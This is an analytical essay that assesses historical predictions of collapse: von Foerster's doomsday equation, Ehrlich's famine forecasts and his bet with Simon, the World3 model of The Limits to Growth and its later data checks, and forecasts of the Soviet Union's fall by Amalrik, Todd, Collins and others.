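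Rocha is probably right that von Foerster did not expect an infinite population. Still, the paper says "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years". It adds that people's great-great-grandchildren will not starve but "will be squeezed to death". It calls the control mechanism extraordinarily difficult to set up, so the authors were recommending a check on growth more than predicting one. Some readers took the warning literally. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* presented von Foerster as the latest person "to cry extinction of the human race". In 1962 the three authors published a reply to their critics titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies".

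It is fairest to call the equation a projection whose main assumption stopped holding within about a decade. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. This is true of the equation, but the paper's last section contains an appeal for people to have fewer children.

### Ehrlich's famines

Von Foerster and colleagues assumed that technology would keep feeding everyone, but Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, thought it was already too late to prevent mass famine. *The Population Bomb* (1968), which he wrote with his wife Anne, although only his name was on the cover, begins, "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." The book predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s even if emergency programmes began immediately, and that nothing could prevent a substantial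 rise in the world's death rate. Later editions changed the period to the 1970s and 1980s.

Others shared Ehrlich's view. The monsoon had failed in India in 1965 and 1966, and the country was depending on huge shipments of American wheat. In 1967 the brothers William and Paul Paddock published *Famine 1975!*, which argued that the United States should send its limited food aid only to countries that could still be saved.

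Ehrlich's prediction was unusually clear for a prediction of collapse. It gave a period and a rough number, and it did not depend on what governments did next. It was also badly wrong. The large famines of the two decades, including those in Bangladesh, Cambodia and Ethiopia, killed a few million people in total. "Hundreds of millions" reasonably means at least 200 million, and five million deaths would be 2.5 per cent of that. Even China's famine of 1959–61, probably the deadliest in history, killed some tens of millions, so Ehrlich was predicting the equivalent of several such disasters within ten or twenty years.

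The death rate fell from roughly 13 deaths per thousand people a year in the late 1960s to roughly 9 in 1990.

The famines that occurred give only limited support to Ehrlich's explanation. Cambodia's famine followed the Khmer Rouge's seizure of power, and war made Ethiopia's much worse. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen showed that Bangladesh had more food per person in 1974, the year of its famine, than in the years just before and after. Floods had put farm labourers out of work while the price of rice rose sharply, and they starved because they could not afford the food that was available.

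### The new wheat and rice

Most of all, Ehrlich underestimated a change in farming that had already begun. In Mexico, the American plant breeder Norman Borlaug had developed wheat with short, stiff stems. Traditional wheat grows tall, and with a lot of fertiliser its heavy heads pull the plants over and much of the grain is lost. Short wheat stays upright, so extra fertiliser produces extra grain. Breeders in the Philippines released a short-stemmed rice, IR8, in 1966.

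India imported 18,000 tonnes of Mexican wheat seed that year. Its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. Ehrlich had written that he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation who thought India would be self-sufficient in food by 1971, "if ever". India was close to self-sufficiency by then, though it had to import grain again after bad harvests later in the decade. Since 1968 the world's population has more than doubled, and its grain harvest has grown faster still.

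The book is unlikely to have helped prevent the famines it predicted. Fear of hunger was one motive for the crop-breeding programmes, but they began in the 1940s, and the new seed was in Indian fields two years before the book came out. Ehrlich had also undercut any claim that his warning prevented the famines by saying that no emergency programme could work.

### Ehrlich's defence

Ehrlich never accepted that the book was basically wrong. In *The Population Bomb Revisited* (2009), Paul and Anne Ehrlich argued that critics had treated its scenarios as predictions. The book contains three imagined futures, with wars, plagues and famines, and says that none will come true as described. The Ehrlichs conceded that the scenarios were far off, especially in timing. Their argument is a good defence of the scenarios, but Ehrlich made the famine forecast in his own voice on the first page, outside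 any scenario.

A second defence is that the deaths did occur. In *The Population Explosion* (1990), the Ehrlichs wrote that at least 200 million people, mostly children, had died of hunger and hunger-related diseases since 1968. Such totals include children weakened by a poor diet who then died of measles or diarrhoea. These deaths are as real as famine deaths, and far more numerous. But they were already common in 1968, when Ehrlich predicted something much worse. If his prediction had come true, the death rate would have risen.

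Ehrlich also said that timing means something different to an ecologist than to an ordinary person, and that the new crops had only postponed the problem. Borlaug partly agreed. When he accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970, he said that the success of his work would be temporary unless population growth slowed, which it later did. A later food crisis is still possible because modern farming uses up groundwater and depends on large amounts of fertiliser, but such a crisis would not make the forecast for the 1970s correct.

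Ehrlich once gave odds on something close to a collapse. *New Scientist* reported in 1971 that he had told a London audience he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000. Even money implies a probability of 50 per cent, which gives the forecast a Brier score of 0.25, the same as a guess made with no information.

### The bet on five metals

Ehrlich's best-known opponent was Julian Simon, an economist at the University of Illinois. Simon thought that shortages resolve themselves because scarcity raises a material's price, which gives people a reason to look for more of it, use less or find a substitute. He also thought that a larger population would have more people to think of solutions. Ehrlich thought that growing demand for a finite supply would push prices up, a fear that *The Limits to Growth* had helped to spread in 1972.

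In 1980 Simon offered to bet on the price of any raw material. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Holdren and John Harte, accepted and picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Perry (2026) writes in *Should we fear falling birth rates more than overpopulation?* that Simon and Ehrlich were really betting on how many people the Earth could carry.

The bet covered $200 worth of each of five metals at September 1980 prices, $1,000 in all. Ten years later, the two sides would price the same quantities again, adjusting for inflation. If the metals cost more, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay it. Ehrlich's side could lose at most $1,000, while Simon's possible loss had no limit.

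The world gained more than 800 million people during the decade, but all five metals became cheaper in real terms. Together they lost more than half their value, and in October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Simon had some luck with the dates. Metal prices were high in 1980 after the commodity boom of the 1970s, and tin crashed in 1985 when an international agreement that had propped up its price collapsed. In 2010 the economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski calculated that Ehrlich would have won the same bet in about 61 per cent of the ten-year periods since 1900.

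That figure is weaker than it sounds, because periods that start a year apart share nine of their ten years. A century contains only ten separate decades, and six wins out of ten could be chance. The figure still shows that the 1990 result was little evidence for either man's theory. A win for Ehrlich would have been equally weak evidence, partly because the price of a metal like tungsten has very little to do with whether people starve.

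Ehrlich made a similar point, saying that the bet meant nothing and comparing Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and reports that all is well as he passes the tenth floor. In 1995 he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on 15 trends over the following decade, at $1,000 each. They expected, for example, higher temperatures, more carbon dioxide in the air and less cropland per person. Simon refused because he had only offered to bet on direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy and the price of materials. He thought that most of the 15 trends could get worse while people's lives got better.

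## The Limits to Growth and its computer model

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) used a computer model, World3, in which population, factories, farmland, mines and pollution all affect one another. The doomsday equation had included only population. Four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, wrote the book for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, businesspeople and officials. It sold millions of copies. In the model's best-known run, industry and population grow into the twenty-first century and then collapse.

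Researchers have since compared the model with real data several times, which is rare for a prediction of collapse. The model has mostly matched the data well, but this is weaker evidence of a coming collapse than it seems.

### How World3 works

World3 uses system dynamics, a method that Jay Forrester developed at MIT. The modeller lists a system's stocks, which are quantities that build up or run down, and writes equations for the flows that fill and empty them. A computer then calculates how the stocks and flows change in small time steps, in this case from 1900 to 2100. World3's main stocks are population, industrial capital (factories and machines), farmland, non-renewable resources and long-lived pollution, and about a hundred causal links connect the model's parts. Each stock is a single world total, so the model has no countries, trade or wars.

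Two feedback loops drive growth. More people have more children, and more factories make more goods, including the machinery for further factories. Deaths and the wearing out of machines counteract this growth. Other loops link the stocks. Farms depend on industry for tractors and fertiliser. Less food or health care per person raises the death rate, and pollution harms both crops and people. As people get richer, they want fewer children.

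Many of these effects come late. For example, Meadows and colleagues calculated that if the world steadily phased out the pesticide DDT between 1970 and 2000, the amount in fish would still rise for 11 years and would not return to its 1970 level until 1995. Parents in the model also take a generation or two to adjust their family size to a higher income. Because of such delays, a population or an industry can keep growing past the level its environment can support, which modellers call overshoot.

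Some of the model's links rest on good statistics and others on guesses. There were hardly any global data on how pollution shortens lives, so Meadows and colleagues tried several possible curves. The choice made little difference to the model's general behaviour. They settled on a curve in which ten times the pollution of 1970 has almost no effect on lifespan and a hundred times has a very large effect.

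The model's best-known collapse results from the growing share of industrial capital that mining and drilling require. Extraction takes 5 per cent of industrial capital until about half of the original resources are gone. The share then rises steeply because the remaining ores and fuels are poorer and harder to reach. *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008) gives the share as 60 per cent when a quarter of the resources remain.

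A simplified example shows why this stops growth. Suppose an economy has 100 units of capital, and each unit outside extraction makes a third of a unit of goods a year. Firms reinvest a quarter of those goods, and 7 units of capital wear out each year. If extraction takes 5 units, the other 95 make about 32 units of goods, firms reinvest about 8, and capital grows. If extraction takes 50, firms can reinvest only about 4, and capital shrinks. With these numbers, capital stops growing once extraction takes 16 units.

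### The standard run

For the "standard run", which later writers call "business as usual", Meadows and colleagues assumed no great change in human values or in how the world economy had worked since 1900. They also assumed that the world in 1970 had enough resources to last 250 years at that year's rate of use.

Growth makes 250 years much shorter than it sounds. If a stock would last s years at constant use, and use grows at a yearly rate r, it lasts

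ln(1 + r × s) / r years

If resource use grows by 4 per cent a year, a 250-year supply lasts 60 years, and half of it is gone after 45, in about 2015. Doubling the supply moves the halfway point only to about 2030. World3's calculation is more complicated, since its resource use depends on population and wealth, but this growth in use is the main reason a much larger stock adds so little time.

The collapse then unfolds in stages, which Turner (2014), in *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, dates from the model's output:

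- from the early twenty-first century, extraction takes a growing share of capital;
- from about 2015, investment no longer replaces worn-out machinery, and industrial output per person falls steeply;
- farms and hospitals, which depend on industrial goods, produce less;
- from about 2020, the death rate rises;
- from about 2030, population falls by around half a billion per decade.

Population peaks well after industry because of the delays. Average living standards end up close to those of the early twentieth century.

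Meadows and colleagues also tried to prevent the collapse in their model. When they doubled the resources, industry grew larger and pollution caused the collapse instead. Adding recycling, so that each product needed only a quarter as much new material, did not help, because pollution still rose. Combining practically unlimited resources with recycling, cleaner industry, doubled crop yields and worldwide birth control delayed the collapse until late in the century. The model settled into a steady state only when people also chose to have two children and to stop expanding industry.

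### What the 1972 book predicted

Meadows and colleagues wrote that their graphs were "not exact predictions". They left off the vertical scales and called the exact timing of events "not meaningful". They compared the model to a ball thrown into the air. Anyone can predict that the ball will rise, slow down and fall, but predicting where and when it will land takes much more information.

*The Limits to Growth* made one firm claim, that unless the system changed in a major way, the growth of both industry and population would stop within a hundred years "at the latest". It describes the model as, if anything, too optimistic, because the model left out wars and epidemics and used hopeful values wherever the correct ones were uncertain.

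The standard run is therefore a projection. The claim about growth is close to a forecast because it has a deadline and an outcome, but its condition is hard to judge. After fifty years of falling birth rates, new crops and solar power, people could disagree about whether the system has changed in a "major" way.

Critics have often wrongly accused the book of predicting that resources would run out or society would collapse by 2000. In every run of the model, industry and population are still growing in that year. Turner traces part of the confusion to a table of mineral reserves. One column showed how long known reserves would last if consumption grew and there were no new discoveries, which for oil was 20 years. The next column assumed five times the known reserves and gave 50 years for oil. Critics quoted the first column as the book's prediction and ignored the second.

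### Turner's comparisons

Turner, a researcher at the Australian science agency CSIRO, compared three of the 1972 runs with data for 1970–2000. The three runs were the standard run, the run with every technological improvement ("comprehensive technology") and the steady state ("stabilized world"). He compared the eight quantities plotted in the book: population, birth rate, death rate, industrial output, food and services per person, remaining resources, and pollution.

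Turner needed substitute measures for several of the model's variables. He measured services by electricity use and literacy, and pollution by the carbon dioxide added to the air since 1900. For resources, he counted only energy, using a low and a high estimate of how much the Earth originally held. He then calculated each run's typical error as a percentage of the average observed value.

The standard run fitted the data best by a clear margin, with errors below 20 per cent for every variable except the death rate. In 2000, its food per person differed from the real figure by about 5 per cent, and its industrial output per person was within 15 per cent. The technology run's figure for services was 35 per cent too high when compared with actual electricity use and 80 per cent too high when compared with literacy.

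This is an impressive result for a model built without data from after 1970. But the other two runs assumed big changes that nobody made, such as a recycling programme starting in 1975. Their poor fit shows that the world did not adopt those policies, but not that it will collapse without them.

Turner argued that a fundamental flaw in World3 would have spread through its many links and worsened the fit elsewhere. But in his own results, birth and death rates both fell faster than in the standard run, and the two errors cancelled out, so total population looked right. The parts of the model that cause the collapse had also hardly come into play by 2000. Turner estimated that between 76 and 91 per cent of energy resources remained, so extraction was still cheap, and pollution was far below the level at which it does serious harm in the model. A mistake in either part could not yet have shown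 up in the comparison.

In 2014 Turner extended the comparison to 2010 and concluded, much more boldly, that the early stages of collapse could come within a decade "or might even be underway". He added that preparing for collapse might now matter more than trying to avoid it. His figures for industrial output stopped in 2007, before the financial crisis that he thought might be the first sign of collapse. The economist John Quiggin, in *Is global collapse imminent?* (2015), described naming 2015 as "a pretty big call", since the year was then less than four months away.

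Turner also used evidence from oil, reasoning that the share of capital needed for extraction roughly equals the share of energy needed to produce energy. Oil producers were getting back 10 to 20 units of energy for each unit they used, which implies a share of 5 to 10 per cent. This agrees with World3 for a half-used resource. But the model also gives 5 per cent for a plentiful resource, so the comparison does little to test the steep part of the curve. The share would reach half only if the return fell to about 2 units.

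Turner thought it reasonable to expect that experience and new technology would make oil from fracking and similar techniques easier to extract, so he also ran the model with extraction costs kept low for longer. In that run, the collapse came one to two decades later and was steeper. He still saw a sign of limits in the price at which the new oil became profitable, around $70 a barrel. Within months the price of oil had halved, largely because American producers were pumping so much.

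As a dated forecast, the standard run was a false alarm, because industrial output per person did not fall sharply in 2015 or in the decade after.

### Four futures with the same past

The next comparison was Gaya Branderhorst's Harvard master's thesis, *Update to Limits to Growth* (2020), which Turner supervised. She published it as a journal article in 2021 under the name Gaya Herrington. Branderhorst used the 2004 version of World3, with two extra variables, human welfare and ecological footprint (the land and water needed to support what people consume). She compared ten variables with four runs: business as usual, business as usual with doubled resources, comprehensive technology, and the stabilized world.

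For each variable, she measured how far each run was from the latest data, how far its rate of change was from the real one, and its average error over time. A run counted as a "closest fit" if it matched the data better than the others and stayed within set margins. If runs tied, each counted as a closest fit. The comprehensive technology run had seven closest fits, doubled resources six, business as usual four and the stabilized world three.

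Branderhorst had expected the business-as-usual scenario to fit the data best. In a summary for the Club of Rome, *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), she wrote that she knew of no other model that had forecast so accurately several decades ahead. Yet the two best-fitting scenarios end very differently. Doubled resources leads to a collapse from pollution, while comprehensive technology, in the 2004 version, leads only to a moderate decline as the cost of all the technology becomes a burden.

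The table gives some of her results as the percentage by which each run was above or below the latest data. Where she used several measures of one variable, the table shows each result or the range.

| Variable | Business as usual | Doubled resources | Comprehensive technology | Stabilized world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | −6 | −5 | −5 | −11 |
| Food per person | −13 | −12 | −11 | −8 |
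| Industrial output per person | −1, −11 | −7, 9 | −6, 9 | −9, −2 |
| Human welfare | −3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Resources remaining | −15 to 15 | −15 to 15 | −15 to 16 | −15 to 16 |
| Pollution | −20, 59 | −20, 59 | −20, 59 | −19, 62 |

The four runs are nearly identical on resources and pollution, the two variables that cause the collapses. Even the stabilized world, which avoids collapse, is within about 10 per cent of the data on most of the other variables. Its new policies begin only in 2002, so it had little time to diverge. Branderhorst notes that for several variables the runs separate clearly only after 2020.

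A good fit can only be evidence for collapse if the data would have been less likely without one:

new odds of collapse = old odds × (chance of the data if collapse is coming ÷ chance of the data if it is not)

If all the runs fit about equally well, the fraction is close to 1 and the odds barely change. The scores depend on small differences. The comprehensive technology run scored best on human welfare because its rate of change differed from the real one by 42 per cent, within the 50 per cent margin, while two other runs differed by 66 and 70 per cent. Branderhorst warned that one more year of data could change that result, and called her findings preliminary.

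### Refitting the model

In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Nebel, Kling and colleagues changed the model's settings to match the data as closely as possible, instead of choosing among existing runs. A computer adjusted 35 settings, such as how long machinery lasts, one at a time. After each round, it kept the change that most reduced the total error across eight sets of data, mostly covering the last 50 years.

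The total error fell by 18 per cent compared with business as usual. The fit improved for industry, pollution, services, population and ecological footprint, but got worse for food, resources and human welfare. The refitted model still shows a collapse caused by a shortage of resources, which comes between 2024 and 2030.

Nebel and colleagues summarize the main effect as higher peaks that come a few years later. This is true of food, and population also peaks slightly higher and later. Industry peaks higher but earlier. Pollution peaks about 50 years later, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the peak is higher or lower than before.

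Some of the new settings are hard to believe. The share of working-age people in the labour force rises from 75 to 102 per cent, which is impossible. The delay before pollution does harm goes from 20 years to 116. Average machinery life rises from 2 years to 15, though the 2 looks like a mistake, since the original World3 used 14. Adjusting 35 settings can improve the model's fit without making it a more accurate description of the world.

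The search did not settle how many resources the world has either. Different starting points led to a stock slightly below the original assumption or up to about 30 per cent above it, with similar fits to the data. Every version of the model ended in collapse, which Nebel and colleagues take as a sign that the pattern is robust. It may be, but all the versions share the same equations, and the data cover only the period of growth. Nebel and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that the model's links hold only while the curves are rising and that the timing of the peak "cannot be relied upon".

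The timing of the collapse had been in doubt since the 1970s, when critics changed three of World3's industrial settings by 10 per cent from 1970 onwards and got very different curves. Turner repeated the test and found that the collapse still came, but only after industrial output per person had stayed level for decades. This supports the claim that World3 tends to overshoot. But a small error in the settings can move the date by a generation, so the date from any one run deserves little confidence.

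Nebel and colleagues thought the turn might already be visible. The world death rate rose in 2020 for the first time since 1964, and the United Nations Human Development Index fell. Both changes coincided with the Covid-19 pandemic and had largely reversed by 2023.

### Nordhaus and the missing prices

In 1973 William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize, published the best-known criticism, "World Dynamics: Measurement without Data". Branderhorst quotes his complaint that "not a single relationship or variable is drawn from actual data". The website Resilience, in an account hostile to the paper, notes that Nordhaus was criticizing Forrester, whose world model was a simpler forerunner of World3.

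Forrester and two colleagues replied in *The debate on World dynamics* (1974). They said they had used historical data to choose the model's numbers, though without the statistical methods that economists prefer. They also objected that Nordhaus had examined equations one at a time and so missed the feedback between them. Nordhaus's complaint about data applies less to World3, whose builders published a long technical account of their sources in 1974.

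The economic objection is more serious. World3 has no prices, so it leaves out the process Julian Simon relied on in his bet with Ehrlich, in which a scarce material becomes more expensive and people respond by using less of it or replacing it. In the model, scarcity mainly increases the capital needed for extraction. Other economists, including Robert Solow and Carl Kaysen, made the same objection. Wang and Zhi (2025), in *Sustainability Risks under Lotka-Volterra Dynamics*, still list the neglect of markets and innovation among the main criticisms of the model.

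Turner answers that the model doesn't need prices because its builders based its responses on how real economies had reacted to scarcity. That is reasonable for the kinds of scarcity seen before 1970, but a worldwide shortage of resources in general had never happened, so the builders had no evidence of how economies would react to one.

Economists usually describe production with a formula such as

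output = A × K^a × R^b × L^(1−a−b)

where K is capital, R is resources, L is labour and A is the level of technology. If b is 0.1 and resource use falls by 2 per cent a year, output loses only about 0.2 per cent a year, which modest technical progress can make up. Nordhaus (1992) returned to the debate after a second Limits book and estimated that such constraints would slow growth by roughly a quarter to a third of a percentage point a year.

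This formula has the opposite weakness to World3. It lets capital and technology replace resources almost without limit, so an economy could keep growing on an ever-smaller supply of materials. In World3, the cost of extraction eventually outweighs every other factor. The two sides disagree mainly about what happens when resources are very scarce, and neither has data from those conditions.

Defenders of the book also doubt that markets and governments will react in time. Solow expected rising scarcity to create public demand for taxes on scarce resources. Branderhorst replies that this has not happened, and that fossil fuels instead receive subsidies worth 6.5 per cent of world output. Most of that sum is the unpaid cost of pollution rather than money from governments, but this supports the point that prices leave out much of the damage.

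The critics have been largely right so far about the size of the resource stock. Since 1970 the world has burned more than twice the oil reserves known at the time without running out. Randers accepted in 2000 that fossil fuels were more plentiful than the standard run assumed, and he came to see pollution, especially greenhouse gases, as the more likely limit. That is consistent with the 1972 book, which included a run with doubled resources. But the argument then depends on the effects of pollution, the part of the model based most on guesswork.

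In the 2004 version of World3, enough technological innovation now prevents an outright collapse, which partly meets the critics' objection about technology. Branderhorst considers the required rate of innovation very optimistic by historical standards.

### What to measure by 2035

The model's runs should now be diverging, so the next ten years of data will tell us more about which run fits best than the last fifty did. The table compares the dated standard run with recent figures.

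| Measure | Standard run | Recent figures |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial output per person | falls steeply from about 2015 | manufacturing per person rose by about a sixth from 2015 to 2024 |
| Food per person | falls after industry does | record cereal harvest in 2025, about 365 kg per person, compared with roughly 350 in 2015 |
| Death rate | rises from about 2020 | rose in 2020–21, then fell back below 8 per 1,000 |
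| Population | falls from about 2030 | about 8.3 billion in 2026, growing by some 70 million a year |

World industrial production grew again in 2025, and faster than population. In the refitted model, the decline could still be a few years away, but if industrial output and food per person are both higher in 2035 than they are now, that model's forecast will have failed too. A recession would not count as the predicted decline, which would have to last for years and have no other obvious cause, such as a war or a pandemic.

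The share of investment that goes into extraction may be the most useful figure, because it tests the cause of the collapse directly. The International Energy Agency put investment in oil, gas and coal at about $1.1 trillion for 2025, or roughly 4 per cent of world investment. The comparison with World3 is rough, because the model measures the share of existing capital, not of new investment. But if resource depletion is about to stop growth, this share should climb quickly past 10 per cent and keep rising. If it is still around 4 per cent in 2035, a collapse from scarce resources is not close.

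The United Nations expects the world's population to reach about 8.9 billion in 2035 and peak in the 2080s because people are having fewer children. In the model's standard run, population falls because death rates rise. A 2035 population below the UN projection would therefore support the model only if death rates had risen.

These measurements will be a weaker test of the run with doubled resources, in which pollution causes a later collapse. The best early sign of that collapse would be a lasting fall in food per person as a warmer climate damages harvests, and it might not appear until after 2035 even if the run is right. The book's own claim, that growth will stop by 2100 unless the system changes, could remain unresolved for most of the century.

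## Who predicted the end of the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union did collapse, unlike the world economy that World3 modeled, so the forecasts can be graded separately on date, mechanism, the form of the ending and the forecaster's confidence.

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, tried to revive a stagnant economy and relaxed the Communist Party's control. In 1989 he let the communist governments of eastern Europe fall. Over the next two years the Soviet economy broke down, several republics declared independence, and in August 1991 hardliners tried and failed to seize power in Moscow. By the end of December the Union had split into fifteen states. There were wars on its edges, in the Caucasus, Moldova and Tajikistan, but no general civil war.

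The best-known forecasters were the retired French officer Michel Garder, the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik, the French scholars Emmanuel Todd and Hélène Carrère d'Encausse, and the American sociologist Randall Collins. None gave a probability, so the last column of the table is a judgement based on their wording.

| Forecaster | Date | Mechanism | Form of the ending | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
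| Garder (1965) | by 1970 | technical elite turns against the party | non-communist takeover with military help | high |
| Amalrik (written in 1969) | 1980–85 | long war with China | violent break-up or a loose federation | high about the end, low about the year |
| Todd (1976) | in 10, 20 or 30 years | economic stagnation | failed reforms, then secession | high |
| Carrère d'Encausse (1978) | none | growing Muslim population | unclear | moderate |
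| Collins (1980) | in 30 to 50 years | enemies on all sides and overextension | split into republics after a defeat or political crisis | high for the long run |
| What happened | 1991 | failed reforms, economic crisis, national movements | mostly peaceful split into republics | |

### Amalrik's war and Todd's death rates

Garder, who had worked in military intelligence, thought the Soviet regime now served only the people who profited from it and was too rigid to compromise with its engineers and scientists. He therefore expected the engineers and scientists to take power with help from senior officers. But the people who tried to seize power with military help in 1991 were communists who wanted to save the Union. Garder lived to see it break up that year, 21 years later than he had predicted.

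Amalrik wrote *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?* soon after Soviet and Chinese troops fought over a river island. He expected China to turn such skirmishes into total war. With the Soviet army tied down in the east, he thought, Germany would reunite, eastern Europe would break away, and new states would form in the non-Russian borderlands. He had little basis for the year. He first chose 1980 because it was a round number, and a friend talked him into 1984 as a reference to George Orwell's novel.

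The war with China that Amalrik predicted never came, but the other causes he gave look more accurate. Democracy Digest's *How great powers fall apart* lists among them weariness with constant foreign intervention, and brutal crackdowns that would set the nationalities against one another. Amalrik also thought that part of the elite would eventually decide it was safer without Moscow. Something close to this happened in December 1991, when the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus agreed to dissolve the Union.

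The political scientist Charles King has argued that the Soviet war in Afghanistan took the place of the war with China that Amalrik predicted. The Afghan war was long and demoralising, but it was a guerrilla war in a small neighbouring country, and the forecast is much easier to satisfy if any exhausting war counts. Amalrik also gave two possible endings, anarchy and national hatred or a peaceful federation like the British Commonwealth, which together cover most of the ways a multinational state can break up.

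Todd was 25 when he published *La chute finale* ("The Final Fall"). Soviet production figures were unreliable, so he used figures the government had less reason to invent, such as births, suicides, foreign trade and infant deaths. The official infant death rate rose from 22.9 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 27.9 in 1974, after which the government stopped publishing it. Such a rise is very unusual in an industrial country at peace. Todd concluded that the Soviet economy had stagnated and was falling behind even those of the eastern European satellites, and that badly managed reforms would lead the non-Russian republics to secede.

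Todd's forecast is the best of the five. The Soviet Union ended within his window of 1986 to 2006, although that window is wide, and the failed reform and secession he predicted fairly describe Gorbachev's last years. The rise in recorded infant deaths was weaker evidence than it seemed, because part of it probably came from better record-keeping in Central Asia.

Carrère d'Encausse also used population figures. In *L'Empire éclaté* ("The Shattered Empire"), she pointed out that Russians and other Europeans ran the country but had few children, while the Muslim republics had high birth rates and little power. She expected this imbalance to put a fatal strain on the state's legitimacy. She was right that nationality was a weak point but wrong about which nationalities mattered. The Baltic republics, Georgia, Armenia and Moldova boycotted Gorbachev's March 1991 referendum on keeping the Union,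 while more than 90 per cent of voters in the Central Asian republics chose to keep it. Kazakhstan was the last republic to declare independence.

### Collins's geopolitical theory

Collins published his theory in 1978 and applied it to the Soviet Union two years later. Collins (2002) writes in *Geopolitics in an Era of Internationalism* that he derived the theory's principles from historical atlases of China, the Middle East and the Mediterranean. The Soviet forecast was therefore close to an out-of-sample test, which is rare for a theory of collapse.

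The theory treats a state as an organisation that controls territory by force. A state holds a place if it can concentrate more force there than any rival can. Collins used five principles to explain why borders move:

- States with more people and more total output expand at the expense of smaller and poorer ones. Output per person matters less, because a large poor country can support a bigger army than a small rich one.
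- States with enemies on only a few sides, which Collins calls marchland states, have an advantage over states with enemies all around them.
- States in the middle get drawn into shifting alliances, and over time they tend to break into pieces.
- These advantages build up over centuries until a few large states remain, which then fight very destructive wars or exhaust each other.
- The further a state extends its control from home, the more it spends on transport and supply, until it can no longer match its enemies at the frontier.

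The last principle, overextension, explains how a strong state can lose to a weaker one. Suppose that moving military resources uses up 20 per cent of the original amount for every 1,000 kilometres. A state with 100 units can then apply only 40 at a frontier 3,000 kilometres away, while a rival with 50 units and a base 500 kilometres from the same frontier can apply 45.

Collins argues that popular discontent brings down a state only when the state's ability to use force is already in crisis, usually because military spending has drained its finances or a defeat has discredited its rulers. This is why, in his account, empires that grew over centuries tend to collapse within a few years.

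Brzechczyn's *O dwóch prognozach upadku realnego socjalizmu* ("On Two Forecasts of the Fall of Real Socialism") describes how Collins applied this to Russia. Moscow began as a small state on the north-eastern edge of Russian settlement, with fewer neighbours than its rivals. It absorbed the other Russian lands between about 1390 and 1520, and Siberia later gave it a safe frontier in the east. The Second World War and the Cold War ended this advantage. The Soviet Union now faced NATO to the west, a hostile China to the south and the United States across the sea from Siberia, which made it a state in the middle.

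The Soviet Union had also lost its advantage in resources. By Collins's figures for the 1970s, it and its allies had 478 million people, compared with 493 million in NATO and 960 million in China. They produced $1,027 billion a year, compared with NATO's $3,815 billion, and had 5.5 million soldiers against their opponents' 9.3 million. The Soviet bloc was therefore supporting about 5,400 soldiers for every billion dollars of output, while its opponents were supporting about 2,400, even without counting China's output.

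Collins expected a military defeat or political crisis, followed by an accelerating break-up. He also correctly predicted that the country would split along the borders of its republics. He reasoned that the republics' governments, though they had no real power, would keep national identities alive, and that the republics could become separate states once Moscow weakened.

The date is harder to derive from the theory. Collins's chapter *The future decline of the Russian Empire* (1986) states that geopolitical patterns take at least fifty years to have an effect. Russia lost its sheltered position around 1945, which would put the effects in the 1990s at the earliest. But the theory has no formula for calculating the year of collapse from the level of strain. *Two forecasts by Randall Collins* (Tsirel, 2017) describes the forecast as collapse in the next 30 to 50 years, which would mean between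 2010 and 2030 if Collins was counting from 1980.

### How much credit Collins deserves

Collins later counted his 1980 forecast as a success because it had identified the strains that brought down the Soviet empire. This is a narrower claim than having predicted the collapse. In his account, Gorbachev gave up eastern Europe because he needed to reduce Soviet military commitments, and the revolts that followed eventually broke up the Union.

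In a 1995 message to a mailing list, *Dear wsnetters*, the sociologist Edward Tiryakian suggested that anyone who checked Collins's writings from before 1990 might question how much of a prediction he had made about the Soviet collapse. Sanderson (1995), in a reply headed *re: collapse*, confirmed that Collins had made the prediction but thought it might have been "a piece of luck".

Tiryakian had a point about the date. In the 1986 text, as Brzechczyn quotes it, Collins expected the empire's long fragmentation to happen in the twenty-first and twenty-second centuries. That fits poorly with 30 to 50 years, and the Union broke up before either period began. If Collins meant "at some point within fifty years", he was right, but the range was so wide that he deserves little credit for the date.

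Luck could explain some of Collins's success. If the yearly risk is constant, Kemp's average lifespan of 155 years for the largest states implies a chance of roughly 28 per cent that such a state will end within fifty years. Even if Collins's theory had made collapse in that period certain, his success would raise the odds that the theory is right by a factor of less than four. By the same calculation, the chance of collapse within eleven years was only about 7 per cent, but the theory had not predicted collapse that soon.

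Scholars also dispute the mechanism. Tsirel agrees that Collins identified something important but thinks the economy mattered more, because Marxist doctrine required socialism to beat capitalism economically and it visibly had not. Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, questions the logic of overextension in *Russia geography and empire*. When he put the theory into equations, they did not produce imperial decline. If supply costs rise with distance, an empire should stop growing when further conquest would cost more than it brings in. It shrinks only if the model also includes something else, such as a delay that lets the empire grow too large before the costs arrive.

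In *Теории исторической динамики Рэндалла Коллинза и контекст российской политики* ("Randall Collins's Theories of Historical Dynamics and the Context of Russian Politics"), Rozov (2012) defends Collins against critics who say he neglects internal causes. Rozov replies that a theory can usefully cover one aspect of an event, and that Collins does link military strain to shortages, lost legitimacy and ethnic tension. He adds that nobody else had a general theory, built on other cases, from which the Soviet collapse followed. This is a strong argument for taking the theory seriously, but it would take forecasts for many states to show that the theory can tell which will collapse and which will not.

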